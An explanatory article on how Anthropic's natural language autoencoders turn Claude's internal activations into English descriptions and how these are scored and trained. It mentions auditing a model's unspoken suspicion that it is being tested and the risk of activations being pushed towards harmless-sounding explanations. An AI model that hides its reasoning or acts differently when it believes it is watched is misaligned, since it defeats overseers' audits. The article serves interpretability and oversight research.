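# How Anthropic's Natural Language Autoencoders are trained to explain Claude's activations

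## Why an activation's meaning cannot be checked directly

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of language models that together describe another language model's internal state in English. The verbalizer takes a vector (a list of numbers) from inside the model under study and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor receives only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the vector. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced the method on May 7, 2026, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained NLAs for three of the company's Claude models, Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and used them in the safety audit of Opus 4.6 before its release. They also published their training code and finished NLAs for several open models.

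Auditors want a tool that explains activations because a model can represent things that never appear in its output, such as a suspicion that the conversation is a test. But nobody can train the verbalizer on activation descriptions they know to be correct.

### From tokens to activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 50,257 tokens. The 2020 blog post *interpreting GPT*, by the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist, describes how the model computes. The largest version of GPT-2 first looks up each token of the text in a table and replaces it with a vector, a list of 1,600 learned numbers. After that, it computes only with vectors, one at each token position.

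The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 48 of them in this version of GPT-2. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between positions, so that the vector at "bank" can come to reflect the word "river" earlier in the sentence. It also contains a block that processes each position on its own. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it:

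vector after the block = vector before the block + update

Researchers call the running vector at a token position the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by the unembedding matrix to get a score for each token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

For NLAs, an activation is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one token position. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) explains that in the early layers, this value holds little more than the identity of the current token. At the final layer, a single multiplication turns it into a prediction. Whatever the model works out between those points has to pass through the activations there, and NLAs use activations from a layer in the middle or somewhat later.

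A passage of 1,000 tokens gives GPT-2 48,000 activations, or nearly 77 million numbers. A bigger obstacle to reading them than their quantity is that, in theory, the individual numbers have no meaning of their own. One could rotate the whole space, adjust the model's weights to match, and get the same output from entirely different numbers. Real models depart somewhat from this theory, which *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, another Anthropic study, tentatively attributes to a detail of the training algorithm. But this departure doesn't reveal what the activations mean. Concepts seem to correspond to directions in the space, which are patterns across many numbers, and these patterns probably overlap. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) summarises the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents more features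 than its vectors have dimensions.

### No answer key

Researchers usually teach a model to turn one thing into another by showing it matched pairs, such as French sentences with their English translations. They can't do this for activations because nobody can write the matching English descriptions.

*J-Space* (2026), an explainer on Hugging Face, gives the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has" to a small, open, 34-layer version of Google's Gemma 3. To continue sensibly, the model has to get from webs to a spider, and from a spider to eight legs. At layer 20, the activation at the last word, "has", might already encode a spider, the number eight, or only the expectation that some body part will come next. To write the correct label for this vector, someone would already need to know what it encodes, which is what the label is supposed to tell them.

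Neither the prompt nor the model's output can serve as a label for what an activation means. The activation may drop much of the preceding text, and it may contain conclusions that the text never states. The output comes after further layers of computation and may leave out what the activation encoded. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues face this problem with one of the states they most wanted to detect, a model's unspoken belief that it is being tested. They acknowledge that they have no ground truth for their measurements, because the belief is unobservable. Instead, they can change the input in ways that should make the belief stronger or weaker, and check whether the measurement changes accordingly.

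Researchers can also test a guess about an activation by altering the activation. *J-Space* describes a test on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which Anthropic researchers replaced the spider component with an ant component, and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. This is good evidence that the model was using "spider" as an intermediate step. Šekrst and Geld regard intervention as the best available standard, but they point out that tracing a model's computation this way takes a great deal of human effort for every prompt. The researchers also had to suspect "spider" before they could replace it, so an auditor who does not yet know what to look for needs something that proposes guesses.

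### Lists without labels, sentences with them

The logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT*, needs the least compute of these tools. It takes an activation from an intermediate layer, skips the remaining layers, and applies the unembedding, as if the model ended there. On the Gemma prompt, the lower layers yield fragments such as "been" and "not". The words "spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29.

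The method needs no labels or training, but it assumes that middle layers use the same coordinates as the last one, which is less accurate for earlier layers. *Verbalizable Representations* offers a correction, the Jacobian lens, which measures how small changes to an activation affect the model's later output, averaged over a thousand prompts. With this lens, "spiders" appears in Gemma at layer 21. The result is still a ranked list of single tokens, and a list containing "spider" and "legs" doesn't show whether the text mentioned a spider or the model inferred one. Nostalgebraist had warned from the start that activations presumably hold other information that no method of scoring tokens would reveal.

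Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) drop the restriction to the model's own vocabulary. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a restricted code. In an SAE, the restriction is that only a few entries of the code may be active at once, so the network rewrites an activation *h* as a short weighted sum:

*h* ≈ *w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + …

Each *d* is a direction from a large dictionary that the network learns during training, and each *w* measures how strongly that direction is present. Training needs no labels because the activation is both the input and the target.

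Training rewards the SAE only for reconstruction, as Šekrst and Geld stress, so directions that mean nothing to a person would score just as well. Someone therefore has to label the directions afterwards. The research group EleutherAI describes a typical procedure of collecting the passages in which a direction is most active, listing the tokens it makes more likely, and writing an explanation that fits. The label may describe only something that tends to accompany the direction, and may then fail on new text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that the dictionary can have gaps in unpredictable places. Even with perfect labels, the user has to work out how a weighted list of features fits together.

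Other researchers tried to get explanations in sentences directly. Some placed an activation into the prompt of an ordinary language model and asked what it meant, which works to a degree, but training a model for the task works much better. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to answer free-form questions about activations. Four of the NLA report's authors, including Fraser-Taliente and Kantamneni, also worked on that study. An activation oracle starts as a copy of the target model, the model whose activations are being explained. Its prompt contains placeholder tokens and a question, and the researchers add the activations to the oracle's residual stream at the placeholders, at an early layer.

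Training took about a million examples, all from situations in which the answer was available from the source text:

- In some conversations, the target model had an instruction to adopt a certain manner, such as talking like a pirate, and the oracle had to answer questions about the assistant's behaviour.
- Seven existing classification datasets supplied yes/no questions, for instance whether a film review was positive.
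- From ordinary text, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations.

The oracles' training on known answers carried over, to some extent, to a different kind of case. In one test, the target models had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever stating it, and the word did not appear in the prompt. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool.

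Researchers can train an oracle only on cases where they can learn the truth about an activation some other way, but they then use it on cases where they can't. It is hard to establish how far the training carries over, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see this as the core limitation of all such methods. Good examples are hard to produce even for the known cases. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that language models are poor at writing or judging suitable questions and answers, and recommends inspection by hand. One evaluation cited in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found that about half of the free-text answers from a set of publicly released oracles were too generic to check.

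The question itself gives the oracle a hint. If an auditor asks whether the target model represents the user as Russian, the oracle may produce a plausible answer without drawing on the activation. The oracle may also make inferences that the target model has not made. Anthropic's summary of the oracle work gives the example of a target model that represents several facts about a user but has not concluded that the user is Irish. An oracle could combine those facts and report "Irish" as though the target model had done so. *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) examines the broader question of whether such descriptions contain anything that one could not get from the input text. Oracles also answer only the questions that someone thinks to ask.

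### Judging a description by the round trip

Like an oracle, an NLA describes activations in sentences, but it is trained like an autoencoder. The verbalizer turns an activation into text, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call an explanation. The reconstructor turns the explanation back into a vector, and both models score better the closer this vector is to the original. Nobody has to know what the activation means, because the score depends only on comparing the two vectors. Any text the target model can process can therefore be used for training, and the verbalizer isn't given a question that could bias its answer.

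Anthropic's plain-language account, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), explains that researchers cannot check directly whether an explanation is accurate, so they consider it good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. But an explanation can meet that standard without accurately describing what the activation represents. Suppose a verbalizer responded to the Gemma activation by writing out the prompt, "the animal that spins webs has". A reconstructor that began as a copy of the same model could process those words much as the original did and produce a very similar vector. The explanation would score very well, but the reader would still not know whether the model had inferred "spider" by layer 20.

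Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note more generally that nothing in the training objective requires an explanation to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation. Šekrst and Geld build their critique on this point, arguing that a successful reconstruction proves that an explanation is sufficient to identify an activation, not that it describes the activation correctly. The NLA team answers with the empirical finding that explanations become more informative during training. They also look for support from independent methods before relying on any one finding.

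### Several inventors

Kit Fraser-Taliente invented the original NLA method while he was in the Anthropic Fellows Program, and a larger team at the company then developed it for Claude. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the AI safety researchers Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt had independently proposed a similar design in 2023, which they called a Consistency Lens. Roger later advised the NLA project in its early stages.

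Slava Chalnev independently developed nearly the same method, called Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles. The name comes from a check on translation, in which a sentence translated into another language and back should roughly match the original. Chalnev used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and limited each description to 128 tokens. The first stage of training used labelled examples. Reinforcement learning then rewarded descriptions from which a second model could rebuild the activation.

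The system did well by the round-trip standard. Chalnev had it describe and rebuild 1,000 activations, and 95.7% of the rebuilt vectors were closest to their own originals. The descriptions were much less accurate. For a passage in which Alice gives apples to Bob, one description had Sarah giving away marbles. On sums with two-digit answers, the descriptions never contained the right result, although a simple classifier trained on the same activations could recover its first digit every time, so the activations held information that was missing from the descriptions.

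Chalnev concluded that the outputs are often plausible but lose a lot of information, and that they are usually guesses about the text around an activation rather than good descriptions of the activation. Chalnev also saw no way to tell whether the describing model had found a conclusion in the vector or inferred it from the guessed context. Some of these failures may come from the small model and short descriptions, whereas Anthropic's verbalizers are far larger and can write several hundred tokens. But a larger model does not change what the reward measures, and it may well be better at guessing the context.

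## The two modules and the reconstruction score

The easiest way to see what an NLA's score measures is to follow one activation through the system. Suppose a researcher wants to know what Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, represents at the word "has" in the prompt about the animal that spins webs. The researcher runs the prompt through the model and saves the residual stream at that word, at one layer. The rest takes five steps:

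1. The NLA code divides the saved vector by its own length, so that the result has length 1.
2. It multiplies this vector by a constant and inserts it into the verbalizer's prompt, in the place of one token.
3. The verbalizer writes an explanation.
4. The reconstructor, a copy of the target model without its upper layers, reads the explanation inside a prompt of its own.
5. A learned map turns the reconstructor's activation at the last token of that prompt into the rebuilt vector, and the code compares it with the vector from step 1.

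*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes the target model's weights as frozen while the other two models train. The blog post *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* points out that this prevents any training signal from running from the explanations back to the target model, so nothing pushes the model towards activations that produce harmless-sounding text.

### Rescaling the activation

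Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale every activation to length 1 to keep training stable. The original lengths vary considerably between models, token positions and fine-tuned versions, according to *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), in which Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues tested the released NLAs on modified models.

These differences matter because the training loss is a squared distance. If one activation is 100 times longer than another and both are rebuilt with the same proportional error, the longer one contributes 10,000 times as much to the loss. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) notes that a few tokens have activations ten to a hundred times longer than any other token's. When SAEs rebuilt the activations of Qwen3-8B, fewer than one token in a thousand accounted for essentially all of the error at layers 6 to 15. Fraser-Taliente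 and colleagues found rare outliers of this kind in Gemma-3-27B. Without rescaling, an NLA could improve its score mainly by rebuilding the activations of a handful of unusual tokens more accurately.

Rescaling removes the activation's original length from the NLA's input. If a model used length to encode something, such as its confidence in a conclusion, the verbalizer could not recover it from that activation. The reconstruction score would not reflect the omission either, because the code compares the rebuilt vector with the rescaled one.

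### From vector to text

The verbalizer has the same architecture as the target model, including all of its layers. Its fixed prompt casts the model as a meticulous AI researcher investigating activation vectors, and asks for four or five snippets of text that describe the vector's semantic content. The prompt contains a special token between a pair of "concept" tags. The code replaces this token's embedding, the learned vector that the model would normally look up for it, with the rescaled activation.

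The verbalizer is given the activation but not the text it came from. The rest of the prompt is always the same, so two explanations can differ only because the activations differ or because sampling is random.

The activation comes from deep inside the target model, but it enters the verbalizer at the bottom, where the layers normally process embeddings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the verbalizer is sensitive to the constant that sets the length of the inserted vector. For the open models, they chose a large constant, which makes the vector much longer than a typical embedding. They have not studied the mechanism carefully, but they hypothesize that a long vector passes through the early layers with little change until it reaches layers that can already process activations from the chosen layer.

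This is plausible because the blocks in most current models rescale their input to a standard size before computing an update. A longer vector therefore doesn't get a larger update, and an update of a given size changes its direction less.

To choose the constant, the team trains the verbalizer twice at each of a range of values, once on activations paired with the correct texts and once with the texts assigned at random. A verbalizer trained on random pairs can learn the style and vocabulary of the texts but not which text belongs to which activation. The gap in final loss between the two runs indicates how much the verbalizer uses the information in the vector, so the team picks the constant with the largest gap. The test takes little compute and gives fairly stable results across models, but a longer vector can shift the loss substantially before any training, which makes the comparison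 less reliable.

A simple rule came out of these sweeps:

constant ≈ 75th percentile of the activations' original lengths

The constant is the 75th percentile of activation lengths at the layer the NLA will read, measured over a large body of text. A percentile suits this purpose because a few enormous activations barely affect it, whereas they could greatly raise an average. The team did not adjust the constant again during reinforcement learning, so a value that worked well for supervised training may not be the best one for that stage.

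Multiplying a vector by a constant can change only its length. An affine map, which multiplies the vector by a matrix and then adds a fixed vector, can also change its direction. Training can set both the matrix and the fixed vector, so the map could in principle learn to convert activations into a form that the early layers handle better. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues informally tried a learned affine map at the verbalizer's input and saw a small improvement. They weakly recommend it for future versions.

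One independent reproduction does without a global constant. ceselder, in *nanonla-l24-av-qwen3-8b*, keeps the special token's embedding and adds the activation *v* to the residual stream *r* at layer 1, after matching its length to that of the vector already there:

new *r* = *r* + ‖*r*‖ · *v* / ‖*v*‖

The double bars denote the length of a vector. Karvonen and colleagues devised this formula for their activation oracles. It adjusts to the scale of each model's activations, but it also mixes the inserted activation with whatever the position already held. ceselder tells users not to switch to the original method, which replaces the embedding, because this verbalizer learned from vectors inserted with the formula.

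Once the vector is in place, the verbalizer writes its explanation token by token, drawing each one at random in proportion to its probability (sampling at temperature 1). Lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens more strongly. Because the draws are random, the same activation can yield a different explanation on each run. Blasi Núñez and colleagues therefore drew four explanations per vector, at a temperature of 0.7. When they searched for a particular word, they reported how often a single explanation contained it and how often at least one of the four did.

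The builder also has to limit the length of the explanations. Anthropic's verbalizers write fewer than 500 tokens, and the activations used in training come from passages longer than that, so the verbalizer cannot copy out the entire passage. The explanations do sometimes quote sentences word for word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that when length is tightly limited, describing the model's internal processing may help reconstruction more than quoting the passage, but they do not claim to have shown this.

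Length also determines how much compute an NLA uses. At about 500 tokens per activation, explaining every position in a 10,000-token transcript would require generating five million tokens, and the team considers it impractical to do this for much longer transcripts. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) set a tighter limit of 150 tokens per explanation for Qwen3-8B, a smaller model.

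### From text to vector

The reconstructor's prompt is also fixed. It asks for a summary of a text, which is the explanation enclosed in tags, and ends with an opening "summary" tag. The code takes the reconstructor's activation at the last token of this prompt. Each position in the model can use only the tokens up to that point, and the last position comes after the whole explanation, so its activation can reflect all of it.

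The reconstructor is a copy of the target model that stops at the layer the original activation came from. It doesn't need the later layers, which would turn the activation into a prediction of the next token. According to *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, it also lacks the final normalisation step and the unembedding. A learned affine map replaces them and outputs the rebuilt vector.

The affine map is needed because the copy processes a different text from the target model. In the example, the target model produced its activation while processing "has" in a sentence about an animal, and the reconstructor's activation comes from the end of a prompt containing a description. Both vectors come from the same layer, but Šekrst and Geld explain that they lie in different regions of the space, and the affine map maps one region to the other.

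The missing layers make the reconstructor considerably smaller than the verbalizer. The account that hosts the released NLAs on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, kitft, in *NLA Models*, lists these sizes, in billions of parameters (the learned numbers in a model):

| Target model | Layer | Verbalizer | Reconstructor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 | 8 | 5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 32 | 12 | 8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 41 | 27 | 19 |
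| Llama-3.3-70B | 53 | 71 | 47 |

### Which layer to read

A standard NLA reads a single layer, which the builder must choose before training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used middle-to-late layers, and all three of their main Claude NLAs read a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The open releases use a similar depth, with layer 20 of 28 for Qwen2.5-7B and layer 53 of 80 for Llama-3.3-70B.

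*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* justifies this depth, without citing evidence, by saying that the residual stream two-thirds of the way up is deep enough to carry meaning but has not yet narrowed to what the unembedding uses to predict the next token. This fits the general picture, in which early layers hold little more than the current token and final layers hold the prediction of the next one. A reconstructor for a deeper layer would also need more layers of its own and take more compute to run.

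Two-thirds is not necessarily the right depth for every purpose. Šekrst and Geld object that an NLA trained at that depth leaves all other depths unexamined, and in one of Anthropic's audits the choice of layer changed what the explanations revealed. To check whether a model works out a fact in an early layer and no longer represents it later, a researcher would need to train an NLA on an earlier layer or use one of the newer variants that take several layers as input.

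### The loss and the fraction of variance explained

Let *h* be the rescaled activation and *ĥ* the vector that the reconstructor produces. The reconstruction loss is the squared distance between them, averaged over many activations and over the explanations that the verbalizer might write for each:

loss = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

For two vectors of length 1, this distance depends only on the angle between them. Expanding the square gives

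‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² = ‖*h*‖² + ‖*ĥ*‖² − 2(*h* · *ĥ*) = 2(1 − cosine)

because both squared lengths are 1, and the dot product *h* · *ĥ* of two unit vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. The loss is 0 when the vectors point the same way, 2 when they are at right angles and 4 when they are opposite. Blasi Núñez and colleagues use this form for the training reward, and *Train the Model, Not the Reader* states the objective directly as maximising the cosine.

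The formula holds only if the code also rescales the rebuilt vector, since an affine map can produce vectors of any length. If *ĥ* has length *r*, the squared distance is 1 + *r*² − 2*r* × cosine. This is smallest when *r* equals the cosine, so without rescaling, the reconstructor does best by producing shorter vectors when it has less information. The reduction in loss is larger when the match is poorer. At a cosine of 0.5, the loss is 1 for a unit-length vector and 0.75 for a vector of length 0.5.

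A loss of 0.15 is hard to judge without knowing how well one could do with no explanation at all. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore compare it with the loss of a system that ignores its input and always answers with the average activation, *m*. The result is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − loss / spread

where the spread is the average of ‖*h* − *m*‖². An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction. An FVE of 0 means that the NLA does no better than the constant guess, and a negative value means that it does worse.

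With unit-length activations, the spread has a simple form. Expanding the square again gives an average of ‖*h*‖² − 2(*h* · *m*) + ‖*m*‖². The first term is always 1. The average of *h* is *m* itself, so the average of *h* · *m* is ‖*m*‖², and the whole expression reduces to

spread = 1 − ‖*m*‖²

In other words, the spread is 1 minus the squared length of the average activation *m*. If the activations point in all directions equally, they cancel out, so *m* has length 0 and the spread is 1. If they all point almost the same way, *m* has length close to 1 and the spread is close to 0.

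The following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose that the average activation has a squared length of 0.5. This would happen, for instance, if half of the activations were the vector (1, 0) and the other half (0, 1), which makes the average (0.5, 0.5). The spread is then 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. An NLA with an FVE of 0.7 leaves 30% of that spread unexplained:

loss = (1 − 0.7) × 0.5 = 0.15

If the rebuilt vectors have length 1, then 2(1 − cosine) = 0.15, so the average cosine is 0.925, or an angle of about 22 degrees. For comparison, the average activation has an FVE of 0, and its mean cosine with the activations in this example is about 0.71, or 45 degrees.

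### What the score is relative to

Because FVE divides the loss by the spread, the same accuracy can produce very different scores. The next table keeps the loss from the illustration at 0.15, and the cosine at 0.925, and changes only how similar the activations are to one another:

| Squared length of the average activation | Spread | FVE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
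| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.50 |

Activations from a mixture of news, code, recipes and conversations vary much more than activations taken from the same position in a set of exam questions with one format. An NLA may rebuild both sets equally well in terms of angle and still get a good score on the mixture and a negative one on the exam questions, because the average exam-question activation is already close to each activation in that set. NLAs have scored worse than an average vector on some maths prompts. An auditor who compares twenty versions of the same test scenario is also working with similar activations, so a good score on mixed text gives little assurance that the explanations capture how those versions differ.

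One can avoid this sensitivity by measuring the spread once, on a fixed set of activations. Blasi Núñez and colleagues measure it on the original model's responses to neutral prompts and use the same value for every fine-tuned version, so that the scores are comparable. But a fixed reference can make an NLA look better than it is on a narrow set. For example, if the NLA always reconstructs the average vector of the set in the last row of the table, its loss is 0.1. With a fixed spread of 0.5, its FVE is 0.8, even though nothing in its output distinguishes one prompt from another.

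Researchers also use different formulas under similar names. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* reports "explained variance" for SAEs but divides the error by the total squared length of the activations, without subtracting the average first. On that measure, the NLA in the illustration would score 0.85 instead of 0.70. *nanoNLA gemma4 rl*, the documentation for an independent NLA, says its scores would be about ten points higher against a "mean-norm" baseline. This presumably means an average vector stretched to full length, which is a worse guess and so easier to beat. In the illustration, that change would raise the score from 0.70 to 0.74. The documentation also says the noise in its test is about five points either way, because the test has only 20 prompts.

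Published scores for NLAs are thus less comparable than they look. The Claude NLAs have an FVE between 0.6 and 0.8. In *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, kitft reports 0.752 for the released Qwen2.5-7B verbalizer and its partner, measured on the training mix of half chat and half web text. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports 0.70 for an NLA trained on the same model with a fifth as many documents, and attributes the shortfall from Anthropic's 0.75 to the smaller dataset. That explanation is reasonable, but the 0.70 was measured on web text alone, so if the 0.75 is for the mix with chat, some of the gap could come from a difference in the spread of the activations.

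The post also compares its score of 0.70 with 0.61 for the NLA of Claude Opus 4.6. The target models differ, and their activations may vary by different amounts at the chosen layers, so the lower score doesn't establish that the explanations for Opus 4.6 contain less information.

Bazzani and Mossing provide a more concrete way to judge a score. They trained a reconstructor to rebuild Qwen3-8B's activations from the last 12 tokens of the source text, without an explanation, and it reached an FVE of 0.64 on new documents. An NLA that took 12 neighbouring activations as input reached about 0.8 through its explanations. So on this model, a short quotation from the end of the passage would be enough for a score within the range of the Claude NLAs. Anything else in an explanation, such as an unspoken inference or a plan, can affect only the remaining part of the score, and may not affect it at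 all.

FVE also gives most weight to whatever makes activations differ most. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an extreme case where SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance in the activations. Nearly all of that variance lay along one direction, which the SAEs reconstructed almost exactly. They failed to explain 33% of the variance in the other directions. Scaling the activations to equal length should remove much of this distortion, because no single activation can then outweigh the rest by a factor of thousands.

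The weighting itself remains, however. Suppose that a model's suspicion that it is being tested accounts for 0.005 of the squared length of an activation. With a spread of 0.5, leaving the suspicion out of an otherwise equally good explanation would lower the FVE by only 0.01.

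## The warm start: first training on Claude's guesses

A verbalizer begins as a copy of the target model. A plain copy can't explain activations because it has never processed one as an input. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from plain copies, training was unstable, and the verbalizer in particular wrote nonsense.

Reinforcement learning, the main stage of training, does not easily fix this. The verbalizer writes several explanations of an activation, and training makes the ones that lead to better reconstructions more likely. If all of them are nonsense, training can only favour one kind of nonsense over another. The reconstructor has not yet learned to turn English descriptions into activations either, so nothing pushes the pair towards using words in their ordinary sense. In some of the team's early runs, the text degenerated into garble while the FVE went up, so the garble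 evidently carried information about the activations in a form that no person could read.

Because of these runs, the team added a warm start, a round of supervised training on English descriptions. Nobody can write the correct descriptions, so the team used guesses by Claude Opus 4.5. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the warm start works because language models can already, to some extent, put their own activations into words.

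### Making the training pairs

The procedure for one training pair has three steps:

1. The team takes a snippet of text and cuts it off at a random point, which may fall in the middle of a word.
2. The target model processes the snippet, and the code records the activation at the last token.
3. Claude Opus 4.5 reads the same snippet and describes what a language model would be "thinking about" at the point where it ends.

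Claude guesses from the text alone and never receives the activation. Pairing its guess with the activation relies on the assumption that a good description of the text's most important features will also be a fair description of the activation.

The team then fine-tunes the two models separately. The verbalizer receives the activation *h* in its prompt and learns to predict Claude's guess one token at a time. Its loss is the usual one for language models:

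verbalizer loss = average of −log *p*(next token of the guess | *h*, the guess so far)

The reconstructor learns the reverse task, which is to output *h* when its prompt contains the guess.

If Claude's guess calls a snippet a legal contract, and the activation encodes that fact, the verbalizer can predict the word "contract" better by using the activation than by ignoring it. Over many pairs, it learns which activations go with which descriptions. But Claude's guesses also contain names, dates and quotations that the activation may not hold. For those, the verbalizer can at best produce a detail typical of such a text. The warm start may therefore teach it to confabulate, because it trains the verbalizer to give specifics even where the activation doesn't supply them.

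Later projects have used the same recipe with other models. For their NLAs on Qwen3-8B, Bazzani and Mossing had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write guesses for half a million positions, five from each of 100,000 web documents. Chalnev's system had a different warm start. According to *Cycle consistent activation oracles*, it used about 50,000 examples, a mixture of questions about a model's behaviour and exercises in predicting the tokens around an activation. Those exercises may help explain why the system's descriptions were mostly guesses about the surrounding text.

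### What Claude is asked to write

In its prompt, Anthropic tells Claude that a language model has to predict what comes after a snippet, and asks for the four or five features that matter most for the prediction, in order of importance. Claude should describe each feature in roughly 5 to 15 words and keep the whole answer to 200 words or fewer. Anthropic suggests types of feature to consider, such as an unclosed parenthesis, an unfinished list, the tone, the genre, and the momentum of a story or argument. It also invites Claude to quote from the text. The last feature must describe the very end of the snippet.

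Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give an example from an article about a purge of officials in Korea in 1519, under the Joseon dynasty. The snippet reports that the king's ministers met the next day to decide the fate of a man called Jo, and breaks off in the middle of a name, at "the Annals of the Jos". Claude's guess has five parts:

- The name of the dynasty needs completing, as in earlier mentions of the Annals.
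- The narrative is moving from the arrests to the next day's meeting.
- The style is that of a formal historical chronicle.
- Earlier section headings contain quotations, so the account of the meeting will probably include some dialogue.
- The fragment "Jos" must become "Joseon Dynasty" before anything else can follow.

All of this is a sensible reading of the passage, but anyone could get it from the text alone, without knowing what the target model computed.

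The team says the prompt deliberately "leads the witness". It asks Claude to imagine the internal processing of a hypothetical model, rather than to summarize the text as a neutral prompt would, so that the verbalizer practices something close to its eventual task. After this stage, a typical NLA has an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. The one for Gemma-3-27B started reinforcement learning at 0.38.

### Habits that outlast the warm start

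Claude's guesses are short paragraphs with bold topic headings, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues observe that this style persists through the rest of training. *Some observations about NLA explanations* traces other habits to the prompt. For the open models, the prompt specifies only two or three features, and the finished NLAs write two or three paragraphs, quote heavily, and always discuss the final token in the last paragraph. The post criticizes the open models' explanations for mostly describing surface properties of the text, and suggests using the limited space for a larger number of shorter features.

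The template persists in an explanation published by Bazzani and Mossing. The source text is an announcement of an event of Cornell's Korean Language Program, and it stops at "raise awareness of". After 500 iterations of reinforcement learning, the NLA's explanation still ends with a paragraph about the "final token", which quotes several variants of the phrase and lists what the NLA is "expecting" next.

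The word "expecting" in an explanation is weak evidence that the activation encodes an expectation. Claude's instructions were to write about what a model expects and what it must be thinking about, and the verbalizer learned to write the same way, so it might use "expecting" for any text that breaks off mid-sentence.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt introduces "unknown biases". As a precaution, they mainly used the kind of text that models see in pretraining, such as web pages and books, for the warm start. This text made up about 95% of the corpus for the Claude NLAs, and the rest came from post-training transcripts of earlier Claude models. They reason that raw text, such as an article about the Joseon dynasty, contains no assistant whose motives Opus 4.5 could second-guess, so Claude has to guess only what would help to predict the next words. If the text were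 a conversation with an AI assistant, Claude might speculate about what the assistant wants or suspects, and the verbalizer would learn to repeat that speculation. They say they did not study any of this carefully.

The prompt's list of suggested features doesn't include a model's beliefs about its user or its suspicion of being tested, so a Claude NLA that reports such a suspicion isn't simply following the list. But the list was only meant as inspiration, and Opus 4.5 may have written guesses about suspicions for some of the transcripts in the remaining 5%.

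Šekrst and Geld argue more generally that the explanations are in fluent English because of the warm start and a penalty, applied during reinforcement learning, for moving too far from the warm-started verbalizer's choice of words. The garbled early runs support this argument, since reconstruction improved in those runs without any readable text.

### Planting a love of Carthage

If Claude's guesses determine the style of the explanations, they might determine the content too. Zhang and Turner tested this in 2026 at MATS, a training programme for AI safety research. They trained several NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's released code, changing only the guesses between runs. Each run used 20,000 web documents, with one pass of supervised training for each model, then one pass of reinforcement learning. The control run, which used ordinary guesses, ended at an FVE of 0.70.

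In the simplest test, they added a sentence to every guess in imitation of the Roman senator Cato the Elder: "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." They chose an opinion that Qwen almost certainly doesn't hold. If the finished NLA had kept repeating it, they would have shown that Claude can make another model appear to have an ideology it lacks.

After the supervised stage, the verbalizer reliably ended its explanations with the sentence. Reinforcement learning then removed it completely in fewer than 100 iterations, about 12% of the run. Zhang and Turner attribute this to the 150-token limit on explanations. A sentence that is the same for every activation can't help the reconstructor tell activations apart, so the verbalizer scores better by using those tokens for something that varies.

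A fixed sentence at the end is easy to drop, so Zhang and Turner next asked Claude to weave a love of Carthage into its descriptions. One of the resulting guesses compared the momentum of an unfinished list to Carthage's "legendary merchant networks". These references also disappeared quickly. Carthage appeared in 9% of explanations after 100 iterations and 0.6% after 200. When the run ended at 780 iterations, 2 of 1,000 explanations mentioned the name, one of them in reference to a graduate of Carthage College, and neither expressed admiration for the city. Zhang and Turner suspect the same mechanism, because a metaphor takes more tokens than a plain description of the same feature.

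Given these results, reinforcement learning will probably remove, where tokens are scarce, any of Claude's biases that are unrelated to the text, such as a favourite phrase or a political opinion. It may keep biases that depend on the text. Suppose Claude tended to guess "the model suspects a test" whenever a prompt looked like a safety evaluation. The phrase would give the reconstructor useful information about the prompt, whether or not the target model had any such suspicion, so reinforcement learning could preserve it.

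### Training on false guesses

In one experiment, Zhang and Turner told Claude to identify the important features of each snippet and then write related but entirely false nonsense. One snippet advertised a workshop on *arpilleras*, a Latin American textile art, and ended with the word "wheat". Claude wrote that the craft began in 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages and invented a list of compulsory materials. But it still quoted the last word correctly, as it almost always did in this experiment despite the instruction.

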